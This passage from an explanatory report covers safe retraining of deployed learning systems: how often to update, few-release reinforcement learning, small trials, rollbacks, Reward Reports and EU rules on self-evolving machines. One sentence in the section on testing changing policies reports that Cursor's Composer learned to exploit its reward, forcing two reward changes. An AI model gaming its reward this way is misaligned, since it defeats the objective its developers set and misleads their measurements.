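where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The average improvement grows in proportion to $h$ and the noise only in proportion to its square root, so waiting makes an improvement more certain. If $\mu$ is half of $\sigma$, the results over 144 days are:

| Days between updates | Chance that an update is worse | Expected bad updates |
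|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 44 |
| 4 | 16% | 5.7 |
| 16 | 2.3% | 0.2 |

An even stricter limit on bad updates requires only a moderately longer wait. Reducing the expected number of bad updates tenfold, from 0.2 to 0.02, increases the wait from 16 days to about 28. Another tenfold reduction increases it to about 42 days. Zhou and colleagues prove that, in general, dividing the permitted risk by a constant adds to the waiting time instead of multiplying it.

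They also give a method for choosing the dates. It uses past training runs to estimate the value and risk of every possible switch, then finds the schedule with the highest expected value within a limit on the expected number of bad updates. In simulations and on data from a large stroke trial, these schedules did better than updating at regular intervals with the same risk limit. They helped most when the speed or reliability of learning changed over time.

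The analysis fits a hospital's treatment policy better than a video recommender. It assumes that patients do not change, so a policy never becomes outdated, and that releasing a policy does not affect the data used to train the next one. Neither assumption holds for a recommender that learns from its own users. The analysis also counts a tiny drop in performance and a disaster as one bad update each. A robot's owner cares much more about the disaster, so *pL* is the better measure for robots.

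### Learning with few releases

An operator who updates rarely has to learn a lot from each release. Deployment-efficient learning aims to do this by minimizing the number of different policies that go into use. BREMEN, the method with which Matsushima and colleagues trained simulated robots in 5 to 10 releases, repeats four steps:

1. Release the current policy and collect a large batch of records.
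2. Train several models on all the records so far to predict what each action leads to.
3. Train a new policy to copy the one that has just been in use.
4. Improve the copy inside the learned models, in small steps that keep its behavior close to what the records cover. Then release it.

Four other methods, including soft actor-critic, often made little progress with the same number of releases. From a small batch of 50,000 records of a simulated two-legged runner, BREMEN produced a policy that scored 5,823, up from 4,138 for the policy that had collected the records. Two established offline methods produced policies that scored 1,319 and −597. Releasing either of these two would have replaced a working policy with one that could hardly run. When soft actor-critic had no limit on releases, its final scores were sometimes higher than BREMEN's.

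Later researchers studied how few releases are enough. In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) formally defined the problem and proved lower bounds on the number of releases that hold however large each batch is. *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) cites an algorithm that needs releases in proportion to the number of steps in the task.

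The number of steps in a task can affect how many releases it takes to learn. Suppose a combination lock has 20 steps with 1,000 choices at each, and each release collects 5,000 attempts. The first batch will almost certainly include the right first choice, in about five attempts, but there is only a 0.5% chance that any of those five also has the right second choice. The next release can start from the correct first choice and search for the second, so learning the whole combination takes about 20 releases.

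Few releases also mean more regret. The same paper shows that when releases must be of similar size, "No optimal-regret online learners can be deployment efficient." If a million showings are split evenly across ten releases, the first policy handles 100,000 of them before the system has learned anything. With ten million showings, it handles a million. The regret from this first release grows in proportion to the number of showings, whereas the best online learners' regret grows only with the square root of that number.

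For recommenders, the closest successor is DEPSUE, which Kiyohara and colleagues also tested with two releases. With two releases, it stayed above its safety limit in all 90 runs, but not with five. It explored slightly more with two releases than with one when the old policy was poor or medium, but no more when the old policy was near-optimal. Nobody has yet shown on live users how many releases a recommender needs.

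When the number of policy releases is fixed, their timing can be set in advance or depend on the data. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes the first approach, in which the learner sets its checkpoints in advance and processes the data only when a batch is complete. This suits a company that has to book robots and staff for each test, but it delays the response to a sudden change.

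### Checks before full release

The check that requires the fewest resources is to evaluate the new policy on held-out data, meaning records not used in its training. Engineers can also compute a confidence bound of the kind described earlier and reject the policy if the bound is too low. For a robot, they can run a fixed set of old tasks in a simulator. This detects forgetting only if the set includes tasks the robot has not practiced recently.

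Held-out records, like training records, come from the old policy. If a feedback loop has hidden a good clip for months, the test contains almost no evidence that the clip is good. A candidate policy that repeats the old policy's choices will look safer than one that corrects them.

The next check is a trial on a small share of traffic. Suppose a site with 10 million showings a day and a 5% click rate runs the new policy on 1% of traffic and compares it with another 1% on the old policy. By the rule of thumb from the 20-item example, detecting a fall from 5% to 4% takes about 7,600 showings per group, which is less than two hours of traffic. The trial would lose about 76 clicks in that time, while a full release with the same fault would lose 100,000 a day.

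Small declines are much harder to detect. Detecting a fall from 5% to 4.9% takes 760,000 showings per group, or more than seven days. An operator who updates every two days will have replaced the policy three times by then. If 50 successive updates each reduce the click rate by 0.5% of its current value, each will probably pass its check, but together they reduce the rate by 22%. The operator can detect such a decline by also comparing new policies with a fixed version from months earlier, but this means giving some users outdated recommendations.

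The operator of a robot fleet should try a new policy on one robot first, since robots that share a policy make the same mistakes. To be 95% confident that the policy fails in fewer than 1% of attempts, the operator needs 299 attempts in a row without a failure. At 4.1 minutes per attempt, as in the 96-robot study, that takes one robot about 20 hours. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, or more than eight days. Spreading the attempts over more robots is faster but exposes more machines to a fault. For rare and expensive accidents, limits on force and movement are therefore more useful than a longer trial.

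### Stopping and rolling back

Operators should decide before a trial starts which results will end it, because a bad first hour is easy to explain away. The operator of a recommender might restore the old policy if clicks fall by more than 10%. If the operator checks every hour, the test needs one of the bounds described earlier that stay valid under repeated checks. For a robot, one collision or one reading above a force limit should be enough to end the trial, because waiting for a reliable average would mean allowing more collisions.

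The faster an operator can roll back a bad update, or return to the previous version, the more often it can afford to update. Suppose a bad update loses $50,000 an hour. The loss is $100,000 if the operator takes two hours to notice and reverse the update, as in the earlier calculation, but $12,500 if it takes 15 minutes. With a 2% chance of failure, the expected loss per update falls from $2,000 to $250, and the best interval between updates falls from 2.8 days to about 2.1.

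A rollback works only if the operator has saved all the parts of the learner that must match each other. A neural linear bandit needs the uncertainty matrix that matches its network, and a learner that resumes training needs the value estimates that match its policy. The saved version also has to be recent. In the earlier example, a week-old policy loses $7,000 a day compared with a fresh one.

The bad version's records remain after a rollback. They can be useful examples of what to avoid, but only if each one includes the version number and the probability that version gave to the action. Without these, the next update may treat the bad policy's choices as if the restored policy had made them.

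### Testing a policy that keeps changing

A test result applies only to the version of the policy that was tested. Soft actor-critic can produce 100,000 versions while learning one simulated task, so testing each one 299 times would take about 30 million attempts. Testing only the first version isn't enough, because any later update may cause forgetting or bring back an old mistake. Freezing the policy prevents such changes, but worn grippers and new users can still make an old test result irrelevant.

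Engineers can let a copy of the policy learn continually but release it only at intervals, after checks. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical methods, treats this as the normal way to work, with learning during use, analysis between releases, and repeated redeployment. If the policy has to change between checks, engineers can put limits around it that no update can alter, such as an action filter. They then test the limits once and the policy whenever they can.

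Someone also has to check whether the goal is still right. Gilbert and colleagues propose "Reward Reports," documents that record why designers chose a system's rewards, states and actions. Each report also states when its authors must revise it, such as after an evaluation of the system in use. Cursor had to change its reward twice after Composer learned to exploit it, and a test that used only the original reward could have missed both faults.

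Regulators face the same difficulty when they approve a product that will change after sale. As a solution, Zhou and colleagues point to guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration that lets medical device manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan" describing how they will develop and test future modifications.

### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It has specific rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour," a description that fits a robot that keeps learning after sale. The manufacturer must:

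- include in the risk assessment any hazards that it can foresee from the machine's intended evolution;
- set the limits of the safety functions in advance, and prevent any change to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning;
- keep the machine within its defined task and movement space;
- make it possible to correct the machine at all times so that it stays safe;
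- enable the recording of data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems, with the data kept for one year, and a log of safety software versions, kept for five.

These rules favor the design with fixed limits around a learning policy. A robot may learn to fold shirts faster, as long as it stays within the speed limit that protects people.

An independent body must also assess some machines. A European Parliament summary lists six categories that require this, including safety components with self-evolving behavior based on machine learning. That category depends on the component's function, so it would include a detector that keeps learning when to stop the arm for a person, but not a policy that only learns to fold. The regulation exempts machinery built specially for temporary research use in laboratories, so some experimental robots can learn without meeting any of these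 requirements.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, addresses continued learning more directly. A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification." Recital 128 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale, but under Article 43 the exception covers only changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. As with the American plan for medical devices, a provider can get approval only for a defined range of learning. Article 15 also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs, which is the same feedback loop found in recommenders.

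These obligations do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The list of high-risk uses includes ranking job applicants but not running an ordinary video feed, so a feed's operator can retrain it every minute without an assessment under these rules.

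The same amendment removed machinery, including robots, from the direct application of most of the AI Act's high-risk rules. According to the law firm Cooley, this spares manufacturers from complying with two overlapping laws. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on feedback loops, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. They do not have to reflect Article 43, so the Machinery Regulation's own definition of "substantial modification" still determines which learned changes to a robot need a new assessment. A change meets that definition only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes further protective measures necessary.
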